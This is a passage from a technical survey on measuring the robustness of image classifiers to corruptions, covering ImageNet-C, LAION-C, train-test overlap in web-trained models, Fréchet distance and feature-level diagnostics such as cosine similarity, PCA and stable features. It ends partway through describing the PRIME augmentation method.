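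The last row shows the method that Vaish and colleagues propose, which adds a random sine wave to each colour channel of the training pictures. ImageNet-C-bar's corruptions are unlike those in ImageNet-C, but they include concentric sine waves and single-frequency noise, and at least one of them closely resembles this method's training pictures. The gain of 5.0 points on the 3D corruptions is therefore better evidence for the method than the gain of 7.7 points on ImageNet-C-bar.

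## Testing models trained on images from the open web

Mintun and colleagues could list every transformation that AugMix applies to a training picture, but nobody can do this for CLIP and similar models, because their training pictures come from the web. Many of these models use datasets from LAION, a non-profit organisation. Its largest collection has more than 5.85 billion entries, taken from Common Crawl, a public index of the web (LAION, 2023). Pictures online include shaky phone snapshots, grainy night scenes and files that several websites have compressed in turn. A model that learned from billions of them has probably encountered blur, noise and JPEG artefacts, even if no researcher added any.

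Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that ImageNet-C no longer tests models trained on images from the open web on unfamiliar corruptions. A network trained only on ImageNet photographs must generalise to do well on it, but a web-trained model may get the same score simply because its training data included similar pictures.

*Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* reported in 2021 that pretraining on Instagram pictures cut one network's error rate from 57.5 to 24.2 per cent on a test of paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions. But the paper noted that Instagram has many such images, so nobody could tell whether they were new to the network without looking at its training pictures.

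An engineer whose cameras compress every picture doesn't need to know why a model is accurate on compressed pictures, because the accuracy is useful whatever its source. But that accuracy isn't evidence that the model will be accurate on images with a corruption that is rare online.

### Removing test-like pictures from the training data

The most direct way to measure the effect of overlap is to remove the overlapping pictures and retrain the model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* with ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings. They found that 3.1 per cent of its drawings had near-copies in a LAION collection of 400 million pictures, compared with 0.04 per cent in ImageNet's training set. For each test drawing, they removed every LAION picture that was more similar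 to it than the closest ImageNet picture was. They measured similarity by the cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings.

This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training pictures, and accuracy on the drawings fell only from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14 per cent. The researchers concluded that close look-alikes explained little of CLIP's success.

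However, they had left many other drawings in the training data. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, they removed similar dog sketches but not sketches of other animals. In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues removed renditions, such as drawings, as a whole category. They labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous, trained classifiers on most of these labels, and used the classifiers to select 57 million natural images. A CLIP model trained on this set classified 17.8 per cent of renditions correctly, compared with 39.6 per cent for a model trained on the same number of random LAION pictures. On natural images it was slightly better (39.7 against 37.0 per cent). Most of CLIP's advantage on renditions therefore depended on having seen renditions, though not necessarily of the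 same objects.

Both experiments concern artistic style, so they support Li and colleagues' argument about corruptions only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, because training on a blurred photograph of a dog could help a network recognize a blurred cat. The analogy also suggests that searching the training data for near-copies of test pictures would miss the problem. ImageNet-C's pictures come from a program, so the web probably contains few copies of them but many other pictures with the same kinds of damage. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), which looked for test pictures with close matches in CLIP's training data, found that this overlap helped CLIP on natural changes in the data. CLIP's robustness to those changes did not carry over to the study's other tests.

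Repeating the 2024 experiment for corruptions would require a classifier that separates corrupted photographs from clean ones. Drawings differ fairly clearly from photographs, but almost every web picture is slightly noisy or compressed, so someone would have to decide how much damage makes a photograph corrupted. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect their method to work for other kinds of picture, but they expect some kinds to be hard to characterise.

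### Web-trained models still fail on some familiar corruptions

A model trained on images with a certain corruption may still classify such images poorly. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that one version of CLIP, without further training, classified 37.92 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) found that compression at a quality setting of 25 cut another version's average precision on CIFAR-10 from 0.72 to 0.36. On STL-10, whose pictures are 96 pixels wide instead of 32, precision fell only from 0.95 to 0.81. Picture size may explain some of this, because CLIP enlarges a CIFAR-10 picture to 224 pixels, which turns each damaged pixel into a smear about seven pixels wide. Such smears are probably rare in ordinary web photographs.

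Robustness can also depend on details unrelated to the training images. Before an image enters a network, the software subtracts a fixed number from each colour channel and divides by another. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) found that much of CLIP's weakness against Gaussian noise came from the numbers it uses, and that CLIP became more robust with those commonly used for other vision transformers.

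Recent models that answer questions about pictures handle some alterations much better than others. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested openly available models of up to 30 billion parameters on 49 kinds of alteration. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, the nine models in the main comparison answered between 85 and 91 per cent correctly with clean pictures. Strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points, but mild frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1, more than the same blur did at higher severities. Turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3 points. Of the 42 corruptions with graded severities, only three reduced it by more than that, even at the highest severity: upsampling (a form of resizing), elastic distortion and zoom blur. The largest losses reached 34 points.

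The models tolerated noise and JPEG compression fairly well, but had more trouble with changes that move pixels. This partly fits the idea that models cope better with kinds of images they saw often in training, since the web has more noisy and compressed photographs than upside-down ones. But resizing also moves pixels, and resized pictures are common online. Saxena and colleagues suspect that moving pixels causes trouble because it disrupts the small patches into which vision transformers divide a picture. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

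*Beyond Feature Fidelity* (2026) found similarly small effects for another model on GQA, a collection of questions about photographs. At three increasing severities of noise, the unmodified model answered 59.3, 60.9 and 58.3 per cent correctly. The figures were 57.6, 58.6 and 58.1 for JPEG compression, and 59.3, 59.8 and 55.3 for blur. Accuracy rose from 56.8 to 60.5 per cent as overexposure increased, so differences of a few points may be chance. Small losses are good for the model's users, but they don't show whether it would stay accurate under a corruption absent from its training data.

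### The six distortions in LAION-C

Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to answer that question, with six distortions that they expected to be extremely rare even in web-scale data.

| Distortion | What the program does | Intensity 1 | Intensity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart | 4 regions | 20 regions |
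| Vertical Lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent lines | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Geometric Shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on patches of other pictures, 16 × 16 pixels each | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | By 50 | By 150 to 255 |

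They applied these to ImageNet validation photographs and reduced the labels to 16 broad classes, such as "bird", "boat" and "chair", so that people could take the same test. With 273 photographs per class, this gives

$$16 \times 273 \times 6 \times 5 = 131{,}040$$

pictures. Guessing would be right 1 time in 16, or 6.25 per cent of the time. The researchers set the highest intensities so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would do no better than that.

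Of the 58 models tested, a very large vision transformer called EVA had the best average score, 67.5 per cent. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet scored 19.9 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent on a random subset, but both models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how well current models would do.

### Are the distortions really new?

Measuring exactly how new the test images are to a model would require a precise definition of both the training images and the test images. Li and colleagues call the changes in LAION-C and ImageNet-C "fuzzy in nature" and use three indirect kinds of evidence instead.

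The researchers first searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This shows that the training data contains such pictures, but not how many there are or how much a model learns from them. The search could also miss most examples because it relies on captions, which rarely mention flaws such as motion blur. The researchers report no such search for LAION-C's own distortions. Photographic mosaics and glitch art are established genres, and the Glitched distortion is based on publicly available code for making glitch art. The claim that the six distortions are absent from the web therefore needs other support.

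The LAION-C paper also compares the difficulty of the two tests, on the reasoning that if models solve one test almost perfectly and do much worse on another, the harder test is probably less familiar to them. On a version of ImageNet-C reduced to the same 16 classes as LAION-C, scores had levelled off, while scores on LAION-C were lower and varied widely between models.

But LAION-C could be hard without its distortions being new to the models. The researchers chose distortions that were difficult enough for models, then tuned the top intensities until accuracy fell to chance, so the low scores are partly a result of the test's design. LAION-C is also hard for networks without web-scale training. The ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and Dietterich tested classified about 39 per cent of ImageNet-C images correctly with a thousand possible labels, while the one tested on LAION-C managed 19.9 per cent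 with only 16. The comparison is rough because the two networks had different training recipes, but neither was trained on LAION, so familiarity with its images can't explain the gap.

Some of the difficulty could also mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed for a correct answer. To check this, Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION pictures and trained it further on more than 336,000 ImageNet training pictures with the six distortions. Its accuracy on LAION-C rose sharply:

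| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Most of the pictures therefore still contain enough information to classify them. Under Vertical Lines, accuracy at the highest intensity rose from 19.4 to 90.0 per cent. Stickers are an exception. At intensity 5 the patches hide about 92 per cent of the object, and the model reached only 14.3 per cent even after the extra training. (The published figures for Stickers are inconsistent: the results by intensity average about 45 per cent before the extra training and 61 after, instead of 24.6 and 67.4. Those for Geometric Shapes before training also disagree.)

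The experiment also supports the original worry about ImageNet-C, because it shows how much a model's score can rise when it trains on the test's distortions. Li and colleagues ran the experiment only as an analysis and warn others not to train on LAION-C.

### The Fréchet distance

The remaining evidence is the Fréchet distance between LAION's images and those of each benchmark, which was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the idea to Maurice Fréchet's 1957 paper on the distance between two probability distributions.

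To compute it, a program turns every picture in a collection into an embedding. It calculates the mean embedding $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each number in the embeddings varies and how the numbers vary together. It does the same for the other collection and treats both as multidimensional bell curves. *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (2022) gives the formula:

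$$d = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. With only one number per picture, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If one collection has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the result is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$.

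Because the formula gives a squared distance, the difference between 70 and 40 is smaller than it looks. The square roots are about 8.4 and 6.3, so LAION-C is about a third further from LAION than ImageNet-C is.

Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) show in *The Fault in Our Metrics* that two quite different collections can even have a distance of zero. Their example is two sets of five points, each forming a pentagon, that look different but have the same mean and covariance. They also found that the distance depends on the number of pictures. When they compared random samples of ImageNet with its full training set, the distance was 4.13 for 10,000 pictures and 0.85 for 50,000, although all the pictures came from the same source.

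A bigger problem for LAION-C is that the collections differ in more than corruption. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) tried to recreate ImageNet by searching LAION's captions, and the result looked distinctly unlike the original. Some of both distances must therefore come from the underlying photographs. Li and colleagues give no distance for clean ImageNet pictures, so the corruptions' share is unknown. If the clean distance were 35, for example, ImageNet-C's corruptions would have added only 5 and LAION-C's distortions 35. If it were 10, they would have added 30 and 60.

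The mix of subjects can also change the distance. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) substantially lowered the distance between generated and real pictures by matching the mix of classes that a network assigned to them, without improving the pictures. They worked mainly with features from Inception, a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Li and colleagues used CLIP's features, which may be less sensitive to those labels. But LAION-C contains only 16 broad classes, and if Li and colleagues compared it with all thousand classes of ImageNet-C, the narrower choice of subjects could account for some of the gap. They specify the 16-class version of ImageNet-C when comparing difficulty, but not when measuring the distance.

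The evidence from distance also partly overlaps with the evidence from difficulty. *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020) found a rank correlation of about −0.91 between a test set's Fréchet distance from the training data and a classifier's accuracy on it, so a hard test set will often also be far from the training data. Together, the evidence makes it likely that LAION-C is less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C is, but it does not measure by how much.

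### People and models on the same pictures

Nineteen university students took the LAION-C test in a darkened laboratory. Each student judged 600 pictures, which gave 11,400 answers. Each picture appeared for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students earned a bonus for each block of pictures in which they did well. For each distortion, the table compares the students with the best of the 18 models whose scores the researchers list in full.

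| Distortion | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best models roughly match the best people on three distortions and do far better on the other three. On average across all six, four of the models beat the best human score of 55.2 per cent. Li and colleagues see this as a major change from earlier studies, in which people were far better than networks at recognising distorted objects.

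The gaps in the upper half of the table are too small to mean much. Each student saw only two of the distortions, so the "best person" on each one is the best of only about six people on average. The gaps of 18 to 41 points in the lower half are much harder to attribute to chance. However, only the people had a time limit, and they might have done better with longer to look.

People and models also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

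$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures that a person and a model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If the person is right on 50 per cent of pictures and the model on 70 per cent, they would agree by chance on $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 50$ per cent. If they actually agree on 65 per cent, $\kappa$ is 0.30. Identical patterns of errors would give 1, but the values in the study did not exceed about 0.45.

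One likely reason is that the models use the background. When stickers hide almost the whole object, a patch of water may still be enough to answer "boat". That correct answer isn't good evidence that the model can recognise a boat in a corrupted image. If people can identify only 29 per cent of the pictures under Stickers, many of these pictures are not corruptions in the usual sense, because the subject is no longer recognisable.

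### New distortions are not common ones

Li and colleagues accept that their distortions are artificial. They argue that web training data probably already includes every realistic corruption, so testing models on new ones requires unrealistic distortions. They think such a test is still useful because deployed models will be given unexpected images, and accuracy on unfamiliar distortions indicates how well they will handle those images.

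Nearly any real camera would produce the six distortions in LAION-C so rarely that they would have almost no weight in the average that defines corruption robustness. The benchmark therefore measures accuracy on strange distortions, and it can support a claim about common corruptions only if that accuracy predicts accuracy on other conditions that the model has not seen.

The evidence for that is mixed. Across 40 models that scored at least 60 per cent on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so they put about 83 per cent of model pairs in the same order. General accuracy could explain much of this agreement.

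A model that does well on one LAION-C distortion may do poorly on another. Geometric Shapes and Stickers both cover parts of the picture, but a large BEiT model, another vision transformer, scored 43.8 per cent on Stickers and 11.8 per cent on Geometric Shapes, while the vision transformer from the fine-tuning experiment scored 24.6 and 64.4 per cent before fine-tuning. An engineer worried about leaves on a lens would choose a different model depending on which distortion seemed more relevant. Li and colleagues did not compare the scores with accuracy on photographs of real obstructions, which would help the engineer choose.

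## Examining what corruption does to a model's features

A low accuracy score on corrupted pictures doesn't show what went wrong inside the network, and calculating accuracy requires labelled pictures. Researchers therefore also measure how a corruption changes the embeddings. They compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clean picture and its corrupted copy, or project embeddings onto feature directions, which are directions in embedding space along which some property of the images varies. (Muthukumar and colleagues also use projections, but onto directions in pixel space.) Both measurements are only proxies for accuracy.

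### How the answer can change while similarity stays high

Suppose a network represents each picture by two numbers and answers "cockatoo" when the second number is positive and "egret" when it is negative. A corruption moves the embedding of a cockatoo from (10, 1) to (10, −1). The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

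but the answer changes to "egret". If the corruption had moved the embedding to (−10, 1) instead, the similarity would be −0.98, almost the lowest possible value, and the answer would still be right.

The same can happen in real networks. The last layer usually computes a score $w_a \cdot z$ for each label $a$ from the embedding $z$. Leaving constants aside, label $a$ beats label $b$ when $(w_a - w_b) \cdot z$ is positive, and a corruption changes this lead by

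$$(w_a - w_b) \cdot (\tilde{z} - z)$$

Only movement along the direction $w_a - w_b$ affects the choice between labels $a$ and $b$, but cosine similarity also changes with movement in the many directions that don't affect that choice.

A similarity of 0.98 also means little unless we know how similar clean pictures of different classes are. If the first number were close to 10 for every picture, clean pictures of a cockatoo and an egret would have a similarity of about 0.98 too.

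### Concept bottleneck models on corrupted bird photographs

Zhang and colleagues traced the effects of corruptions through concept bottleneck models. These classifiers have an extra layer of concepts, such as a yellow crest, between the embedding and the answer, so a user can see which concepts led the model to answer "sulphur-crested cockatoo".

The models work in three stages. CLIP turns the picture into an embedding. A concept layer turns the embedding into one score per concept, and standardises each score by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of that concept's scores on clean pictures. A linear layer computes a weighted sum of the standardised scores for each label and picks the label with the highest sum. The researchers fitted everything on clean pictures, changed nothing afterwards, and ran each test picture twice, once clean and once corrupted.

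The table compares three models with different concept layers on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. DCBM takes its concepts from crops of training pictures, Label-free CBM from written names, and Post-hoc CBM, in the version for birds, from 112 labelled attributes. The results are for corruptions at severity 5, averaged over ten types.

| | DCBM | Label-free CBM | Post-hoc CBM |
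|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures (%) | 76 | 75 | 78 |
| Cosine similarity of the embeddings | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Pictures whose top concept changes (%) | 100 | 94 | 89 |
| Accuracy on corrupted pictures (%) | 16 | 23 | 29 |

All three models use the same CLIP network, so the similarity is the same for each and can't help anyone choose between them. At severity 3, where it averages about 0.81, the models classified 35.1, 39.7 and 50.8 per cent of corrupted pictures correctly. A plain linear classifier on the same embeddings reached 59.1 per cent, so the embeddings still contained information that the concept models did not use.

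Tiny numerical changes can have large effects in DCBM. The model converts its concept scores into shares that add up to 1, then standardises them. The ImageNet version has 2,048 concepts, so each share is very small. In one photograph of a cockatoo, deleting random pixels lowered the top concept's share from 0.00066 to 0.00058. But that share has a standard deviation of only 0.00003 on clean pictures, so the standardised score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model classified the bird as an American egret. A monitor that checked the overall size of the shares would miss such failures, because that size changed by less than 0.1 per cent even at severity 5.

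Motion blur also reordered the concepts for the same photograph, but the model still gave the right answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reordering is "necessary but not sufficient" for a mistake. The photograph supports "not sufficient", but reordering isn't always necessary. Suppose two concepts score 3 and 1, label A's score equals the first, and label B's score is twice the second. A wins by 3 to 2. If a corruption raises the second concept's score to 2, the concepts stay in the same order, but B wins by 4 to 3. The researchers also acknowledge that their statistics are correlational and don't show how much of the lost accuracy each stage causes.

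### When similarity does track accuracy

For a single model, similarity can follow accuracy closely. Zhang and colleagues report both for DCBM on the bird photographs under ten corruptions at five severities. Across these 50 cases, the correlation is about 0.95. Each figure is an average over thousands of pictures, so this doesn't mean that similarity can identify the individual pictures the model gets wrong.

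The exceptions matter when comparing different corruptions. With Post-hoc CBM, a similarity of 0.75 corresponded to an accuracy of 23 per cent under JPEG compression, 35 per cent when a large patch hid part of the picture, and 53 per cent when small scattered spots hid part of it. An engineer who looked only at the similarity would think spots from droplets on the lens were as harmful as heavy compression.

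A level of similarity that is safe for one task may also be unsafe for another. When DCBM's similarity was 0.81 under the large patch, its accuracy on ImageNet was 47 per cent. At the same similarity, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a regular grid of pixels missing was only 23 per cent, even though CIFAR-10 is the easier task, with a clean accuracy of about 95 per cent compared with 70 per cent on ImageNet.

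Similarity is more useful for finding out why a particular change to a model helps. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used it this way in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*. Many networks repeatedly subtract an average from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, both estimated from the training pictures. Corruptions shift the features, so these estimates no longer fit. The researchers re-estimated them from 32 unlabelled pictures with the same corruption and severity as the test pictures, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

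Correcting the shifted feature statistics in a ResNet-50 made the features of noisy pictures more similar to those of clean ones at all five severities of Gaussian noise. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, averaged over 15 corruptions, rose from 39.2 to 48.7 per cent. The greater similarity supports the explanation that shifted statistics caused part of the damage, but the researchers showed it only for Gaussian noise. The correction also needs a batch of pictures with the same corruption, which a fixed camera could collect during steady rain but not from a single flash of glare.

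### Principal component analysis

An embedding may have thousands of numbers, and a flat plot can show only two. Principal component analysis chooses two directions that preserve as much of the variation as possible. For embeddings $z_1, \ldots, z_n$ with average $\bar{z}$, the first principal component is the direction $u$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(u \cdot (z_i - \bar{z})\big)^2$$

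This quantity is the variance of the embeddings along $u$. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining variance. For example, the four embeddings (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3) have a variance of 0.5 along the first axis and 4.5 along the second, so the first principal component lies along the second axis and accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance.

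Modas and colleagues used this method to compare the diversity of augmentations. They picked three ImageNet photographs from different classes, made 100 versions of each with AugMix and 100 with PRIME, and plotted their ResNet-50 features along the first two principal components. PRIME's points were more spread out, which the researchers interpreted as greater diversity. They also included DeepAugment, but had only the original and two altered versions of each photograph. Nine points tend to look less spread out than the 300 plotted for AugMix or PRIME, even when both sets come from the same distribution.

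The plot may omit most of the variation. Three hundred embeddings can vary in up to 299 directions. If the variance were 9 and 4 along the first two directions and 0.1 along each of the other 297, the plot would show only 13/42.7, or about 30 per cent, of the total. A method could look narrow in the plot and still vary widely in the directions the plot omits.

Using only three photographs is also a problem, because any three points lie in a plane. If the photographs differ from one another much more than the augmented versions of each photograph do, the first two components will roughly follow the plane through the three originals, and the plot will mostly show the differences between the three subjects. Modas and colleagues also describe running the analysis on the features "extracted for each method". If they ran it separately for each method, the axes represent different directions for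 AugMix and PRIME, so the positions of their points can't be compared.

Even an accurate measure of spread would not show whether the augmentations resemble real corruptions. Suppose a clean picture lies at (0, 0) and its foggy copy at (0, 3). One method produces versions at (−10, 0), (−5, 0), (5, 0) and (10, 0), and another produces versions at (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) and (0, 3). The first method has 50 times the variance of the second, but its closest versions are about 5.8 away from the foggy copy, while the second has a version at exactly the same point. An augmentation that replaced photographs of frogs with photographs of trucks would also have a wide spread but would teach the network wrong labels.

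A wider spread does not guarantee better accuracy on every corruption. AugMix did better than PRIME on two of ImageNet-C's blurs and on fog in CIFAR-10-C (91.9 against 89.8 per cent). The cosine distances that Modas and colleagues calculated between training pictures and test corruptions are more direct evidence than the plot of whether the two resemble each other.

### Features that stay stable under a corruption

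*Suppress and Diversify* defines stability for individual features and tests whether the stable ones matter. Write $P(x)$ for the output of one unit in the network, such as a filter that responds to edges, when the input is picture $x$. The paper calls the whole computation from the picture to that output a pathway. For a corruption $h$, it measures

$$D = \frac{\|P(x) - P(h(x))\|}{\|x - h(x)\|}$$

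which is the change in the output divided by the change in the picture, with both sizes normalised. The pathway is robust at level $\gamma$ for that corruption if the average of $D$ over many pictures is below $\gamma$. For example, if noise changes a picture by 30 units and a feature by 3, the ratio is 0.1, and the feature passes at $\gamma = 0.2$.

In a ResNet-18, the share of stable features was lower in the deeper layers than in the early ones under both Gaussian noise and fog. A stable feature isn't necessarily useful, since a filter that always gives the same output has a ratio of 0 but carries no information about the picture. The ratio's denominator is pixel distance, so a uniform brightening, which changes every pixel, can make features look stable. Filters in the same layer can still be compared under the same corruption, because they share the same denominator.

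The researchers therefore ranked the pathways in the first stage of the ResNet-18 by their average ratio, kept either the more stable half or the less stable half, and set the other half to zero. They then fitted a new linear classifier on clean pictures, for the complete network and for shorter versions ending at earlier layers. Accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted pictures when they kept the more stable half. The paper reports the same advantage across 15 corruption types.

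This is stronger evidence than a plot or a correlation, because the researchers changed the features and measured the effect on accuracy. But a small drop in accuracy under corruption can also result from low clean accuracy. A model that goes from 40 to 35 per cent loses less than one that goes from 70 to 55, yet it makes more mistakes on both clean and corrupted images. The researchers also selected pathways separately for each corruption, so the experiment doesn't show that the stable half would help with a corruption they had not measured.

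*Suppress and Diversify* also turns the idea into a training method. Early in training, the method keeps the half of the first-stage filters whose outputs change least under corruption and replaces the rest with rearranged copies of those it kept, such as flipped ones. The table shows the effect on two ResNet-50 networks. The corruption figures are mean corruption errors, so lower is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar |
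|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Standard, with stable filters | 74.5 | 72.4 | 78.2 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| AugMix, with stable filters | 74.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |

The method improves the ImageNet-C score by more than four points for both the network with standard training and the one trained with AugMix. On the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, it improves the standard network by only 1.2 points and makes the AugMix network slightly worse. Both networks also lose more than a point of accuracy on clean images.

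The gains were also smaller in real bad weather. For six networks that label every pixel of a street scene, the average improvement was about 4 points on artificially corrupted scenes but less than 1 point on photographs taken in fog, rain, snow or at night. One of the networks, Mask2Former, gained 6.3 points on the artificial corruptions and lost 0.2 on the real photographs.

Zhang and colleagues applied a similar idea to concepts. They measured the average change in each concept's score across ten corruptions and five severities, kept the most stable concepts, and retrained the last layer on clean pictures. For DCBM on birds, keeping 256 of the 1,024 concepts raised accuracy at severity 3 from 35.1 to 44.6 per cent and lowered it by 0.5 points on clean pictures. Keeping 256 random concepts gave worse results than keeping the full set.

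They also left each corruption out of the ranking in turn and tested the model on it. DCBM still reached 44.1 per cent, so concepts that were stable under nine corruptions were mostly stable under the tenth too. For Label-free CBM, leaving out the tested corruption reduced the gain from 3.1 to 1.8 points. On ImageNet, the gains were only 0.7 to 1.3 points even when the ranking included the tested corruption.

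### Treating a corruption as a direction

If a corruption moved every embedding the same way, removing a single direction could undo it. *SwordBench* tests this using corruptions from ImageNet-C. One simple method estimates the direction by taking the average embedding of the corrupted pictures, subtracting the average embedding of the clean originals, and scaling the result to length 1. Apart from the scaling, this is the average shift that Mintun and colleagues used to represent a transformation.

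For a direction $v$ and an embedding $z$, the projection $v \cdot z$ is a single number, and a high value suggests that the picture has the corruption. To remove the direction, the program computes

$$\bar{z} = z - (v \cdot z)\,v$$

With $v = (1, 0)$, for example, the embedding (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

The researchers tried this with many ways of choosing $v$ on SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP, using pictures from ten ImageNet classes. Nearly every method detected shot noise and frosted-glass blur almost perfectly. To see whether removing the direction also restored the accuracy, they calculated

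$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{removed}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{corrupted}}}$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{removed}}$ is the accuracy on corrupted pictures after the removal. A value of 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. If accuracy is 90 per cent on clean pictures, 60 on corrupted ones and 63 after the removal, the value is 27/30 = 0.9.

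Removing the difference between averages scored 0.96 for shot noise and 0.91 for frosted-glass blur, meaning it restored only 4 and 9 per cent of the lost accuracy. The best scores from any method in the main comparison were 0.93 and 0.81. Some methods scored above 1, so they made the classifier less accurate than leaving the corruption alone.

The same simple method gave 0.11 for one text watermark, so it restored 89 per cent of the lost accuracy. It probably worked better here because the watermark adds the same thing to every picture, whereas noise and blur destroy details that vary from picture to picture. Removing one direction can't restore lost details such as a cockatoo's crest.

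*SwordBench* also tried the first principal component of a mixture of clean and altered pictures. This component detected shot noise and frosted-glass blur perfectly, but did poorly on the watermark. In the watermark test, removing it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 8.8 points, presumably because the largest variation in that mixture came from the subjects of the photographs. The main axis of a plot can therefore show either a corruption or something the classifier needs, depending on the pictures in it.

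### Which accuracy check to use with each measurement

Measurements of a model's features may predict its failures better when they take the classification task into account. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) found that such measurements predicted performance on new classes better than general statistics of the features, but the study did not test corruptions.

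The table shows when each measurement is informative and which accuracy figures an engineer should ask for with it.

| Measurement | When it is informative | Accuracy to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between clean and corrupted copies | Comparing severities of one corruption, or one model before and after a change | Accuracy of the complete classifier, separately for each corruption and severity |
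| Spread along principal components | Exploring how augmentations differ and choosing examples to inspect | Accuracy after training, on corruptions unlike the augmentations |
| Stability of features or concepts | Deciding which parts of a network to keep | Clean and corrupted accuracy, with the tested corruption left out of the selection |
| Direction of a corruption | Detecting a corruption that is already known | Accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures, before and after removing the direction |

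For outdoor cameras, the engineer can compute similarities or projections on thousands of unlabelled pictures to find conditions in which the features change sharply. People can then label a random sample from each condition. With 400 labelled pictures from foggy days, the measured accuracy will usually be within about five percentage points of the true accuracy. If the accuracy is low, the engineer should reject the classifier for use in fog, even if the similarity is high.

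## Describing part of the set with random filters, warps and colour changes

Modas and colleagues regard the general problem as ill-defined, but they wrote formulas for part of the set. Their method, PRIME, alters training pictures with three formulas that contain random numbers. One filters the picture, one warps it and one changes its colours. These formulas describe the changes that training teaches the network to ignore, whereas measurements of features show how a network reacts to corruptions that someone has already chosen.

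This is a partial characterisation, meaning an exact mathematical description of some corruptions but not necessarily all of them. PRIME is short for "primitives of maximum entropy". The primitives are the three basic changes, and the researchers used the principle of maximum entropy to choose how to draw the random numbers.

### The three formulas

A filter replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours. PRIME's random filter is

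$$\omega(x) = x * (\delta + \omega')$$

The star stands for convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. The filter $\delta$ leaves the picture unchanged, and $\omega'$ is a small grid of random numbers with standard deviation $\sigma_\omega$.

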